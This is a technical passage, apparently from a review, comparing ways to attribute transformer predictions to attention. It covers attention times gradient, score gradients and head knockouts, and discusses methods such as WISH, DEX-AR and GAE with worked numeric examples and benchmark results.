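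For each head, the method computes the score gradients of the image tokens in the row of the position that predicts the word. It then applies the group formula to the tokens with positive score gradients to estimate how far the word's logit would fall if the head could not attend to them. It leaves out tokens with negative score gradients because, over a whole image, the positive and negative terms could cancel and make an influential head appear to have little effect.

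This set maximizes the numerator of the formula, but it doesn't always maximize the estimated drop. If tokens 1 and 2 in the example came from an image and token 3 from the text, only token 1 would have a positive score gradient, and the head would get a *WISH* score of 0.90. Blocking both image tokens would lower the target by 2.1. A head that reads redundant evidence from many image tokens could therefore matter more than its *WISH* score indicates.

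Here, Wahba and colleagues read the logit directly after each head's own layer, not at the model's final output. They compute this "layer logit" with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's last normalisation step and its output matrix to the token's internal vector after an earlier layer.

They tested the formula against real knockouts in six models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, including LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.6V-Flash. For each model they used 924 to 1,137 object words from captions the model wrote for PASCAL VOC images. For each word they blocked one head at a time from its positive image tokens, recomputed the layer and measured the drop in the layer logit. They then ranked the heads by measured drop and by the formula, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when rankings are identical. The median correlation over words was at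 least 0.999 in every model. At the tenth percentile it was 0.988 in LLaVA-1.5 and above 0.999 in the other five.

The agreement is excellent, but the test is easy. The formula handles the softmax exactly, so error can come only from the path between the head's output and the logit. Here that path consists of the rest of one layer, a normalisation step and a matrix multiplication, and a single head changes the token's vector only a little. Almost any network looks linear over such a short path. The correlation is evidence that the formula is correct in a case where it should be, but it is weak evidence about effects that pass through many later layers. When Wahba and colleagues instead ranked heads by the exact drop in the final log-probability, the image maps built from the top heads covered the named objects much less well, so the two measures evidently select different heads. The correlation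 also compares only heads, not the tokens within a head.

The formula saves little computation when processing one word at a time. Exact knockouts, with the layer logit as the readout, took 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as the formula. In batches of 1,024 words, they took 10.7 to 12.7 times as long.

In a second experiment, Wahba and colleagues selected the top heads for each word, about 60 to 70 on average, and blocked all of them at once from the entire image. This time they measured the effect on the final output, as the drop in the word's log-probability in nats (natural-log units). A drop of 0.21 nats multiplies the probability by 0.81, and a drop of 1.75 nats multiplies it by 0.17.

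| Heads blocked from the image | PASCAL VOC | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by *WISH* | 0.21 to 0.88 nats | 0.53 to 1.75 nats |
| Same number, chosen at random | at most 0.04 nats | at most 0.04 nats |
| Chosen by the best rival criterion | 69% of the *WISH* effect | 66% of the *WISH* effect |

The ranges cover the six models, and the percentages are averages over them. *WISH* beat all five rival criteria on every model. Four of the five reached at most 37% of its effect. These four included total attention to the image and two criteria that used the true outline of the object, so a head can attend strongly to an object and have little influence on the word for it.

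These results support ranking heads by the knockout formula, but they don't isolate the effect of subtracting the mean gradient, which is the part of the formula that matters for the choice between weights and scores. The natural control would sum the positive values of $A_j g_j$ over the image tokens, select the same number of heads, and block them in the same way. Neither the paper nor its supplement includes this control. The supplement uses attention times gradient only to draw image maps.

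The criterion that came closest to *WISH* can't replace the missing control. It comes from an earlier method, DEX-AR, and scores a head by its largest positive weight gradient on an image token minus its largest on a text token. It ignores the attention weights and all but two tokens. The subtraction also cancels any constant that the whole row shares, provided both gradients are positive. The criterion therefore already includes a rough kind of centring, and how much exact centring adds is still unknown.

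### When the two removals have different effects in practice

Many models put a lot of attention on the first token, which has a small value vector. The formulas give very different results for such a token. If its value vector were exactly zero, zeroing its weight would change nothing, while knocking it out would multiply the head's output by $1/(1 - A_j)$, or about 4.5 if the token held 78% of the weight.

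Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, ran both removals on such a token in π0.5, a robot-control model that reads camera images and an instruction and produces a sequence of 50 actions. The token is the special start token at the beginning of the model's input. In one early layer it receives 78% of the attention on average, and its value vector has a length of 0.73, against a median of 12.5 for image tokens. Zheng and colleagues either masked its score, which is a knockout, or set its value to zero and kept all the weights. They compared each modified run with an unmodified run that had the same observation and initial noise.

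Across 15 starting situations, zeroing the value changed the final actions by a median of 0.238 (a root-mean-square difference), and masking the score changed them by 0.036. The difference also appeared when the model controlled a simulated robot in 250 kitchen-task episodes:

| Edit to the first token | Successful episodes | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | | |
| Score masked | 116 | +3.6 points | −1.5 to +8.7 |
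| Value zeroed | 140 | +13.2 points | +7.0 to +19.4 |

Zeroing the token's value made the robot more successful, and Zheng and colleagues could not identify why. The size of the gain is uncertain, since a second run on the same tasks gave +6.0 points. But a researcher would have concluded from masking alone that the token hardly matters, and from zeroing alone that it matters a great deal.

The direction of the difference is surprising, because the formulas suggest that masking should disturb the head more. To check this, Zheng and colleagues wrote the two removals as vectors, as above, and measured their size where the attention layer adds its output to the rest of the network. The average change there was 5.67 for masking and 2.96 for zeroing, a ratio of 1.91. (They had to exclude queries that put almost all their weight on the token, which removed about half the queries in the layer where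 the token gets the most attention.) After the signal had passed through the later layers and the repeated steps that refine the actions, zeroing had the larger effect.

Swapping in the first token's value from a different observation changed the actions by only 0.003, so the later layers may rely on that value as a constant. That can't be the whole explanation, because masking removes the same value and does far less harm to the actions. Apparently the extra contribution from the other tokens compensates for the loss downstream, even though it doesn't reproduce the missing vector. An attribution that gives a good local forecast of a head's output can therefore still mislead about the final behaviour. Zheng and colleagues did not compute gradients, so their experiment doesn't show whether either attribution would have predicted the reversal.

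The same study includes a case in which the two removals hardly differ. The first and last of the 50 action tokens together receive only 5.4% of the attention that goes to action tokens, so the choice between masking and zeroing them makes less difference. Masking both raised the success rate by 3.2 points and zeroing both raised it by 2.8, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The success rate did fall under another intervention: giving two tokens near the start of the sequence value directions from another observation lowered it by 28.4 points.

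### An early test with renormalised weights

The question of how to remove attention came up before transformers dominated the field. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the final attention layer of text classifiers, which attended over words or sentences. To remove an item, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. This is exactly a knockout, although they edited the weights rather than the scores. They rescaled because the output vector would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training, which might make the classifier's response unrepresentative.

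Serrano and Smith found that removing the item with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but seldom changed the predicted class. In their recurrent models with attention over sentences, neither removal changed it in 84% to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset. So they ranked the items by supposed importance, removed them from the top, and counted how many removals it took to change the predicted class. A better ranking needs fewer removals. They compared four rankings: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to the attention weight, and by the product of the weight and that gradient.

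In models with an encoder, a component that mixes information between words before the attention layer, ordering by the weight gradient or by attention times gradient often needed far fewer removals than ordering by attention weight. In all 16 of these models, the weight gradient needed fewer removals than the attention weight on at least 1.6 times as many documents as it needed more. Attention times gradient often needed slightly fewer still. In models without an encoder, attention weights did about as well as the weight gradient or better, and attention times gradient still often needed the fewest removals.

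This success under a score-level intervention is weaker evidence for weight-level credit than it seems, because the plain gradient ordering isn't specific to the weight level. Subtracting the row's mean gradient $\bar g$ from every weight gradient $g_j$ doesn't change their order, so ranking by $g_j$ is the same as ranking by $g_j - \bar g$. The subtraction can change the ranking only when the gradients are multiplied by the attention weights, and Serrano and Smith did not try the centred product, $A_j (g_j - \bar g)$.

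The centred product would not necessarily have done better. It predicts the effect of the first removal, but each removal changes the mean gradient of the remaining tokens. A token whose gradient is just below the original mean, like token 2 in the example, gets a negative credit and comes late in the removal order, even if it becomes the main support for the prediction after one removal. A fair comparison would recompute the credits after each removal.

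### The choice of removal can decide the winner

The head from the first section shows how much the choice of test can matter. Its weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and its weight gradients are 2, 4 and −1. Attention times gradient ranks token 1 first, and the score gradient ranks token 2 first. Suppose two researchers compare these attributions with the usual deletion test, in which they remove the token each attribution ranks highest and prefer the attribution whose token causes the larger drop when removed.

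| Attribution | Token ranked first | Drop under weight zeroing | Drop under knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention times gradient | 1 | 1.33 | −0.44 |
| Score gradient | 2 | 0.98 | 0.58 |

A researcher who tests attributions by zeroing attention weights finds attention times gradient more faithful. One who uses knockout instead finds that removing the token ranked highest by attention times gradient strengthens the prediction, and so prefers the score gradient. Both measurements are correct, and the conclusions differ because each attribution approximates a different kind of removal.

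Published comparisons are open to the same effect. Cunningham and Muça Cirone zeroed value vectors to support a credit based on weighted value vectors, and Wahba and colleagues used knockouts to support a ranking based on the knockout formula. Both results are still informative, because an attribution can fail the test that matches it if the rest of the network is far from linear. But doing better under the matching removal is weak evidence against an attribution designed to predict a different removal.

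Deleting words from the input, as the comprehensiveness test does, changes queries, keys and values throughout the model, so it doesn't favour either formula by construction. But it measures something broader than one head's use of a token, so a poor result may have little to do with how the attribution treats the softmax. To compare the two kinds of credit inside a head, an experimenter can remove the token at the weights and, separately, at the scores, and report both results. If the same attribution does better in both tests, the choice of removal can't explain its advantage.

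## What do attention-times-gradient heat maps measure?

The attributions so far have covered one row of one head, but a heat map for a whole prediction has to combine many heads in many layers. The usual method computes attention times gradient in every head, merges the heads, and then multiplies the layers' results together. The result is often close to summing, for each token, the positive values of attention times gradient in the row of the position that makes the prediction. Such a map shows where that position picked up content that supports the target, but not why the heads attended there.

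### The recipe, step by step

Take a vision transformer, an image classifier that cuts the image into patches and treats each patch as a token. It adds a special class token and computes its prediction from that token's final vector. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, summarise the recipe in a form equivalent to

$$\bar A^{(l)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[A^{(l,h)} \odot G^{(l,h)}\right]^+, \qquad C = \bar A^{(N)} \cdots \bar A^{(2)} \bar A^{(1)}$$

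Here $A^{(l,h)}$ is the matrix of attention weights for head $h$ in layer $l$, with one row per query, and $G^{(l,h)}$ contains the weight gradients. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, the plus sign sets negative entries to zero, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The heat map is the class token's row of $C$, without the class token's own entry.

Every step loses something. Multiplying by the weight gradient ignores how the head arrived at its weights, and with that the competition between tokens. (The gradient does include what the copied content goes on to do in later layers, even its effect on where later heads attend.)

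Dropping the negative products makes a token that counts against the target look the same as one that has no effect. It also stops opposing evidence from cancelling. The value bias can make which products are negative depend on how a programmer wrote the model.

Averaging over heads hides which head a token's credit came from, and the result depends on whether negative values are set to zero before or after averaging. If a token gets 0.6 from one head and −0.5 from another, zeroing the negative first gives an average of 0.3, while averaging first gives 0.05. The formula above zeroes negatives first. Wahba and colleagues' baseline for *WISH* sums the heads first.

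The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which passes each token's vector on unchanged before the layer adds to it. Its diagonal entries are 1 whatever the target. The recipe weights attention by its effect on the target but doesn't do the same for the residual connection.

Finally, the matrix multiplication is meant to trace content through several layers. If the class token attends to patch 5 in layer 9, and patch 5 attended to patch 2 in layer 4, the product gives some credit to patch 2.

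### From relevance to raw weights

Multiplying attention matrices layer by layer comes from attention rollout, a 2020 method by Abnar and Zuidema that averages the raw attention weights over heads and adds the identity matrix. Rollout doesn't use the target class, so it produces the same map for "dog" and "cat" in a picture that contains both. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) kept the layer-by-layer product but made the map depend on the class.

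Their first method multiplies the weight gradient by a *relevance* value instead of the raw weight. This value comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with one unit of relevance at the chosen class and passes it backwards. Each operation divides its relevance among its inputs, roughly in proportion to their contributions, so that the total stays the same. The basic rule fails to preserve the total when attention multiplies the weights by the values, because both are computed quantities, so Chefer and colleagues rescale the two shares.

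Relevance already contains information about the target, so multiplying it by the gradient may count that information twice. In a purely linear network, the basic rule gives each attention weight a relevance proportional to $A_j g_j$. Multiplying by $g_j$ again gives $A_j g_j^2$, which is positive even for a token whose weight gradient is negative. The actual method also filters out negative contributions in many layers, so it may not behave this way, but its product is hard to interpret.

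In 2021 the same three researchers published a simpler version, *Generic Attention-model Explainability* (GAE), which uses the raw weight and gives the recipe above. It also handles models that combine images and text. Cui and Fan report that 289 publications in the Web of Science database had cited it by August 2026. Researchers have used it to show which regions of an ultrasound scan indicated cancer, which stretches of sequencing data suggested a missing or duplicated piece of DNA, and which sounds indicated that a recording was fake. In 2026 it is still a standard baseline for newer methods.

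### Does it make sense to multiply the layers' maps?

Cui and Fan argue that it doesn't make sense to multiply attention-times-gradient maps across layers, as rollout does with attention weights. In rollout, each entry is a share of a token's input. If the class token takes 30% of its input from patch 5, and patch 5 took 20% from patch 2, then 6% is a sensible figure for the path through both. But a weight multiplied by its gradient is a contribution to the output, and the product of two contributions isn't itself a contribution.

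They illustrate this with a model that predicts a length in metres. Every entry of a weighted map is then also in metres, so products from two layers are in square metres and products from three layers are in cubic metres. The recipe adds them all together. As a result, explaining twice the logit gives a different picture, although it ought to give the same one. Doubling the target doubles the single-layer terms, quadruples the two-layer terms and multiplies the three-layer terms by eight.

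Their toy model has a class token, two patches and three layers, each with one head and a residual connection. Everything in it is linear, and its output is 0.0955. They report that each layer's weighted map sums to this output, which is true if the map includes the residual connection, weighted by its gradient in the same way. The recipe's own maps cover only the attention part. Working out the two parts separately from the model's numbers gives:

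| Layer | Attention part | Residual part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0370 | 0.0585 | 0.0955 |
| 2 | 0.0619 | 0.0336 | 0.0955 |
| 3 | 0.0572 | 0.0383 | 0.0955 |

Everything that reaches the output passes through every layer by one route or the other, so each layer already accounts for the whole output and the multiplication adds nothing.

Cui and Fan found that the multiplied terms are usually tiny, which helps explain why the maps look reasonable even though those terms are hard to interpret. They computed the head-averaged weighted maps of a standard vision transformer, ViT-base, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The mean entry was about 0.00002, and only 1,066 of 2.3 billion entries reached 0.1. Products of such numbers are much smaller than the numbers themselves, so they add little to the final map. When Cui and Fan removed image tokens in the order given by the full recipe, the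 results were nearly identical to those from using a plain sum of the layers' maps.

This isn't guaranteed to hold elsewhere. In the toy model, making the inputs 10,000 times larger, with the attention weights fixed, makes the multiplied terms dominate. The plain sum then puts the second patch 5% ahead of the first, while the multiplied terms put it 79% ahead. Real networks normalise their vectors, which limits this problem, but DETR, an object detector, had 1,025 entries of 1 or more among 26.5 billion. Adding up the heads instead of averaging them multiplies every entry by the number of heads, which also gives the multiplied terms more influence.

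The plain sum over layers has a clearer meaning than the product. In the toy model, the class token's row of the sum gives the two patches 0.0472 and 0.0496. These total 0.0968, slightly more than the output of 0.0955. The class token starts at zero, so everything it holds at the end came from the patches, and the row adds up how much each transfer contributed to the output. The total exceeds the output by 0.0013 because some content went from the class token to a patch and back, so it was counted twice.

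If the negative values are kept, the sum measures how much support for the target the class token picked up at each position. By the later layers, a patch's vector also contains content from other patches, and the sum credits the position where the class token picked up that content rather than the patch it came from. The multiplication was meant to correct for this, but at the sizes measured in ViT-base it barely does.

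### Averaging gradients from zero attention

A gradient describes only small changes, so attention times gradient can misjudge what happens when a weight goes all the way to zero. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, address this by averaging the gradient over a series of weaker versions of the attention. They multiply all the weights in a layer by a factor $\alpha$, raise $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in 20 steps, and compute

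$$A_j \cdot \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_j}\bigg|_{\alpha = k/20}$$

This is *integrated gradients*, a general attribution method, applied to attention weights. With enough steps, the credits in a layer add up to the change in the target between no attention in that layer and normal attention. Plain attention times gradient has this property only if the rest of the network is linear, in which case the gradient is the same at every step and the two methods agree.

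The attention rows along the path sum to $\alpha$, so at the halfway point each query's weights sum to only 0.5. A softmax can't produce such a row. The method therefore estimates the effect of zeroing a weight more accurately, but it doesn't estimate the effect of knockout any better, because it doesn't redistribute the removed weight to the other tokens.

Hao and colleagues tested it by pruning heads from BERT fine-tuned on four text classification tasks. They ranked heads by their largest credit and compared this ranking with an earlier first-order criterion, the absolute size of attention times gradient for a whole head. The two generally performed similarly. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, keeping only 10% of the heads left accuracy at about 60% with their ranking and about 40% with the first-order one. Pruning removes a head's output without redistributing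 anything, so it is a suitable test for weight-level credit. The averaging may not explain the whole gap, because their ranking also uses a maximum for each head while the first-order criterion uses a total.

They also used the credits to find word patterns that the model relied on too heavily. Inserting one such pattern into the first sentence could reduce accuracy on MNLI's "entailment" examples from 82.87% to 0.8%. The credits therefore helped find words with a large effect on the model, whatever they measure about individual heads.

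### Using the gradient without the weight

Some methods leave out the attention weight, partly because image models, like text models, have attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little content. Multiplying by the weight can make these tokens stand out even when their gradient is small. LeGrad, a 2025 method for vision transformers, uses only the positive gradient as the map. DEX-AR extends the idea to models that write text about images.

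*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) computes the attention-weight gradients for each word the model writes, using the logit read directly after each layer. It multiplies each head's gradients by the image-minus-text difference described earlier, or by zero if that difference is negative, then sums over the heads and rescales the map to run from 0 to 1.

The gradient at an attention weight, without multiplying by the weight itself, measures how much the target would rise per unit of extra attention to a token, even if that token currently gets little or no attention. In the row with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, changing the last token's weight to 0.001 would leave its gradient at 1 (as long as the gradient at the head's output stayed the same), while its attention times gradient would fall to 0.001. A bright patch on a map of the gradient alone may therefore contain useful content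 that received little attention.

Because the published DEX-AR formula leaves out the attention weight, its maps, unlike attention-times-gradient maps, don't depend on the gradients' arbitrary zero point. Subtracting the mean gradient, or moving a value bias, changes all the gradients in a head's row by the same amount. This only shifts the whole map up or down, and the final rescaling removes the shift. The head coefficients don't change either, because they are differences. The maps in *WISH* do depend on the zero point, because Wahba and colleagues set negative gradients to zero before combining heads. They centre the gradients when choosing heads but not when drawing the maps.

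### A map that looks score-level but isn't

Leem and Seo (2024), in *Attention Guided CAM*, use the attention scores directly. They found that the softmax exaggerates the largest scores and produces isolated bright spots, often in a plain background. So they pass each score through a sigmoid, which maps it to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other tokens. They then multiply the result by the positive part of the gradient and sum the products over heads and layers.

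The gradient in this product is still the weight gradient. Leem and Seo argue in a supplementary proof that it approximates the gradient with respect to the sigmoid of the score, but the proof drops the effect of each token's score on the other tokens' weights. This competition between tokens is the whole difference between the weight and score levels. Each dropped effect is small when many tokens share the attention, but together they are exactly as large as the effect that the proof keeps. In the three-token row, keeping only each score's effect on its own weight gives 1.00, 0.63 and 0.16, whereas the true score gradients are 0.45, −0.03 and −0.42.

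The proof then assumes that the remaining factor, the slope of the softmax divided by the slope of the sigmoid, is about 1. For 197 tokens whose scores are all zero, this factor is about 0.02. It also varies with the attention weight, so unlike a constant factor, it can change a single head's heat map.

The sigmoid also depends on the arbitrary offset of the scores. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, it gives 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. Subtracting 4 from each score changes nothing in the model, but the sigmoid then gives 0.12, 0.05 and 0.02, so the ratio of the first token's value to the last token's rises from less than 2 to more than 6. The method is best understood as a weight-level gradient map that replaces the attention weight with a flatter value.

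The flatter substitute may well help to locate objects. Leem and Seo used the same ViT-base model for every method on ImageNet, drew a box around the bright part of each map, and compared that box with the labelled one.

| Method | Overlap with the object (IoU) | Precision | Recall | Perturbation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Chefer's first method | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
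| Leem and Seo's method | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

IoU is the area that two regions share, divided by the total area they cover together. The perturbation score compares removing the least important pixels first with removing the most important first, and a higher score is better. Chefer's first method very reliably finds a small part of the object, which greatly lowers its IoU but affects its perturbation score much less. The sigmoid map covers far more of the object, but its perturbation score is only slightly better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sigmoid, because the methods also combine layers differently.

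### How the maps compare on six models

Wahba and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison. They applied seven methods to six vision-language models. Four of the methods use attention gradients in some form: attention times gradient, Chefer's 2021 method, DEX-AR and *WISH*. Another uses the bare attention weights. TAM, a 2025 method, uses no attention at all. It takes the image tokens' final vectors, checks how strongly each points towards the word, subtracts interference from earlier words and smooths the result. (The seventh, Grad-CAM, works on the vectors of the image tokens where they enter the language model.)

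The deletion test replaces the highest-ranked pixels with an average colour and measures how far the probability the model assigns to its own words falls, so higher is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Lower is better on this test because a good map restores that probability quickly. The other two measures use a hand-drawn outline of the object. One measures how well the map overlaps the outlined region, and the other measures how much of the map's total brightness falls inside it. The scores are averages over the six models, calculated from the published results on PASCAL VOC photographs.

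| Map | Deletion ↑ | Insertion ↓ | Overlap (%) ↑ | Brightness inside (%) ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.61 | 0.79 | 16.0 | 33.9 |
| Attention times gradient | 1.77 | 0.73 | 15.4 | 38.9 |
| Chefer's 2021 method | 1.52 | 0.79 | 14.0 | 32.5 |
| DEX-AR | 1.89 | 0.76 | 23.5 | 28.3 |
| TAM | 1.92 | 0.61 | 29.1 | 39.9 |
| *WISH* | 2.21 | 0.51 | 36.6 | 38.6 |

Multiplying attention by the gradient improves surprisingly little on attention alone. It improves deletion by 10% here, but on COCO captions the two averages are the same (0.81), and on ImageNet the result improves from 0.93 to 0.99. Overlap on PASCAL VOC improves for three models and gets worse for the other three. It drops from 14.2% to 8.6% for Qwen3-VL and rises from 11.2% to 20.0% for LLaVA-1.5.

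Bousselham and colleagues found similar results in their own tests of four models. On ImageNet, attention times gradient scored slightly to moderately better than attention alone in three of the models, and worse in LLaVA-1.5 (1.94 against 2.17, where higher is better).

One possible explanation is that the weights vary far more from token to token than the gradients do, so the product mostly follows the weights. A large constant shared by all the gradients in a row would have the same effect, because it adds a scaled copy of the attention map to the product. Neither paper tests these explanations.

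Chefer's method does no better than the simpler product on most of these measures, as expected if multiplying the layers contributes little. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that multiplication, because the methods differ in other ways. The baseline labelled attention times gradient uses the logit after each layer, while Chefer's method uses the final logit and sums the heads before dropping negative values.

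Much of the improvement with *WISH* comes from choosing heads and smoothing the maps, so its good results are not evidence that dropping the weight is enough by itself. When Wahba and colleagues built their maps from all heads with positive *WISH* scores rather than a selected few, deletion fell from 2.21 to 1.76, about the same as for attention times gradient. Overlap fell to 26.5%, which is still much better than attention times gradient. They also smooth each map by replacing every value with the median of its neighbourhood, and without this step overlap fell from 36.6% to 28.7%.

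DEX-AR also depends on head selection. On PASCAL VOC with LLaVA-1.5, its head coefficients raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.64 to 3.64. This ratio compares the map's brightness inside and outside the object on a logarithmic scale. None of the seven methods computes its map from score gradients, so we can't tell from these results whether a score-level heat map would be better or worse.

### Is a good benchmark score a good defence?

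Supporters of the recipe can answer the theoretical objections by saying that it works. Chefer and colleagues wrote that their goal was to "improve the performance on the acceptable benchmarks of the field", and noted that methods with a clearer theory often do no better on real data.

In Cui and Fan's token-removal test, the plain sum of layers performed almost exactly as well as the full recipe, so the full recipe's success there can't be evidence for its multiplication step. The test does support the part that both versions share, the positive attention times gradient in each layer.

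Cui and Fan also doubt the benchmarks. Comparing a map with a human outline assumes that the model is good and that it uses the same features as people. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, its map should highlight water, but that map would score poorly against a human outline of the boat. Results from *WISH* support this concern. Choosing heads whose gradients already lay inside the human outline gave better overlap with the outline than the *WISH* ranking (41.3% against 36.7%, with 64 heads each), but a worse score on the deletion test of faithfulness (2.07 against 2.19).

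They object that removal tests measure what happens when one thing disappears, while parts of an image work together. They compare this to a couple with a child. Without the father there would be no child, so a removal test gives him all the credit, and it does the same for the mother. Removing pixels can also create images unlike those the model was trained on.

This is a good argument against reading removal effects as shares of a total, but a weaker one against using removals to test a forecast. If someone claims that blanking out a region will make the model less confident, blanking it out is a fair way to check. The result still depends on the kind of removal. EAGLE, a method that searches for image regions by hiding and revealing them, beat *WISH* on the insertion test in all six models, while *WISH* won the deletion test in five. EAGLE's insertion results are unsurprising, because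 that test restores regions one by one and EAGLE selects regions that are enough to bring the word back.

Cui and Fan would judge an attribution by how closely its credits add up to the model's output. This test can catch a bad calculation, but passing it doesn't show that an explanation is good, since giving all the credit to one random patch would also pass. Their alternative applies integrated gradients to the tokens' vectors before each attention layer and adds up each patch's credit over the layers. A patch whose content the class token reads in the last of twelve layers is therefore credited twelve times, while one whose content it reads in the first layer is credited once, even if both contribute equally to the prediction. They show example pictures but deliberately don't test the method on the usual benchmarks, so there is no evidence yet on whether it predicts the effect of any intervention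 better than the method it's meant to replace.

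## How do the two choices disagree on saturated and on diffuse heads?

All the heat maps in the previous section use weight gradients. How much maps of score gradients would differ from them depends on how each head spreads its attention. The two kinds of credit differ mainly in size when a head is *saturated* on a row, meaning it puts nearly all its weight on one token, and mainly in sign when it is *diffuse*, meaning it spreads its weight over many tokens. Many rows in current language models follow a third pattern, in which most of the weight goes to a token with almost no content.

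### Comparing a token with the rest of its row

The mean gradient $\bar g$ includes the token's own gradient, so for a token with 98% of the weight, the difference $g_j - \bar g$ compares the token mostly with itself. It helps to separate the other tokens. Let $m_j$ be the attention-weighted average of their weight gradients. Then

$$\bar g = A_j g_j + (1 - A_j)\, m_j \quad\text{and so}\quad g_j - \bar g = (1 - A_j)(g_j - m_j),$$

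which turns the score gradient into

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = A_j (1 - A_j)(g_j - m_j).$$

Dividing by $1 - A_j$ gives the knockout effect, so the three quantities differ by one factor or one subtraction each.

| Quantity | Formula | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention times gradient | $A_j g_j$ | The drop after weight zeroing |
| Knockout formula | $A_j (g_j - m_j)$ | The drop after knockout |
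| Score gradient | $A_j (1 - A_j)(g_j - m_j)$ | The change per unit of score, for small changes |

The factor $A_j(1 - A_j)$ peaks at 1/4 when the weight is one half (*Echo*, 2026), and it shrinks towards zero as the weight approaches 0 or 1. In *Self-Adjust Softmax*, Zheng and colleagues treat these two extremes as the same problem because training slows down in both. For attribution, the two extremes are quite different. When a token's weight is 0.01, its score gradient is 99% of its knockout effect, so the gradient is small because the token matters little. When the weight is 0.99, the score gradient is only 1% of the knockout effect, so even the most important token in the row can have a small gradient.

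The worked cases below are derivations with made-up numbers and assume, as before, that the target is linear in the head's output.

### Nearly all the weight on one token

Take a row with weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and weight gradients 4, 3 and 1. The mean gradient is 3.96.

| Token | Weight | Weight gradient | Attention times gradient | Drop after knockout | Score gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
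| 1 | 0.98 | 4 | 3.92 | 1.96 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.03 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.030 | −0.030 |

Token 1 gets 100 times as much credit at the weights as at the scores, and the knockout effect is half the credit at the weights. All three numbers are correct. Of the 3.96 that the head contributes to the target, 3.92 comes from token 1's content. If the head could not attend to token 1, the other two tokens would share the weight equally and contribute 2, so the target would drop by 1.96. If token 1's score fell by 0.1, its weight would fall only to 0.978 and the target would drop by 0.004, as the gradient of 0.039 predicts. The score would have to fall by about 3.9 before token 1 lost half its weight, and a derivative doesn't describe changes that large.

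Adding up score gradients over heads causes problems. Suppose a second head attends to the same tokens with weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and has the same weight gradients.

| Credit for token 1 | Saturated head | Second head | Saturated head's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention times gradient | 3.92 | 2.00 | 66% |
| Knockout | 1.96 | 1.00 | 66% |
| Score gradient | 0.039 | 0.50 | 7% |

Either removal would show that the saturated head is the more important of the two, but it contributes almost nothing to the sum of score gradients. A heat map built from such sums would mostly show the heads with diffuse attention.

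Dividing each score gradient by $1 - A_j$ before adding restores the right proportions, but rounding errors can make the result inaccurate. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) measures the *entropy* of attention rows, a measure of spread that is zero when one token has all the weight. In some heads, the entropy stays below a very small value, for example 0.00001, on every query. At that entropy, the other tokens together have less than a millionth of the weight, so the score gradient is less than a millionth of the knockout effect. Subtracting the dominant token's weight from 1 then keeps only about one significant digit in 32-bit arithmetic, and in 16-bit formats the weight rounds to exactly 1. Computing $m_j$ directly from the other tokens' weights is safer than dividing one rounded number by another.

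### Weight spread evenly

Now take four tokens with a weight of 0.25 each and weight gradients of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which average 2.5.

| Token | Weight gradient | Attention times gradient | Drop after knockout | Score gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.17 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.375 |

The size of the score gradient is no longer much of a problem. It is 75% of the knockout effect here, and would be 99.9% with a thousand equal weights. The two choices also give the same order, because with equal weights the score gradient is attention times gradient minus a constant (0.625 in this row). With unequal weights the order can change, as it did for the head in the first section.

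The two choices give opposite signs to half the tokens. If a heat-map method sets negative values to zero, a weight-level map gives the four tokens 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the total brightness, while a score-level map gives 75% to the first token, 25% to the second and nothing to the others. Token 4 appears only on the weight-level map because zeroing its weight lowers the target by 0.25, but masking its score, which redistributes its weight to the other tokens, raises the target from 2.5 to 3.

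The share of negative tokens is one half only because these gradients are symmetric around their mean. If one token in a row of 100 equal weights has a gradient of 200 and the rest have a gradient of 1, the mean is 2.99. Differentiating at the scores then gives the other 99 tokens negative credit, even though they all support the target.

### Most of the weight on a token with almost no value

The third case is an attention sink. Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.8 and a weight gradient of 0, and one ordinary token has a weight of 0.2 and a weight gradient of 5.

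| Token | Weight | Weight gradient | Attention times gradient | Drop after knockout | Score gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −0.8 |
| Other token | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

The head contributes 1 to the target, but it would contribute 5 if the sink were removed and the remaining attention weights renormalized. Weight-level attribution gives the sink zero credit, which correctly predicts the effect of zeroing its weight without renormalizing. Only the score gradient shows that the sink reduces the head's output.

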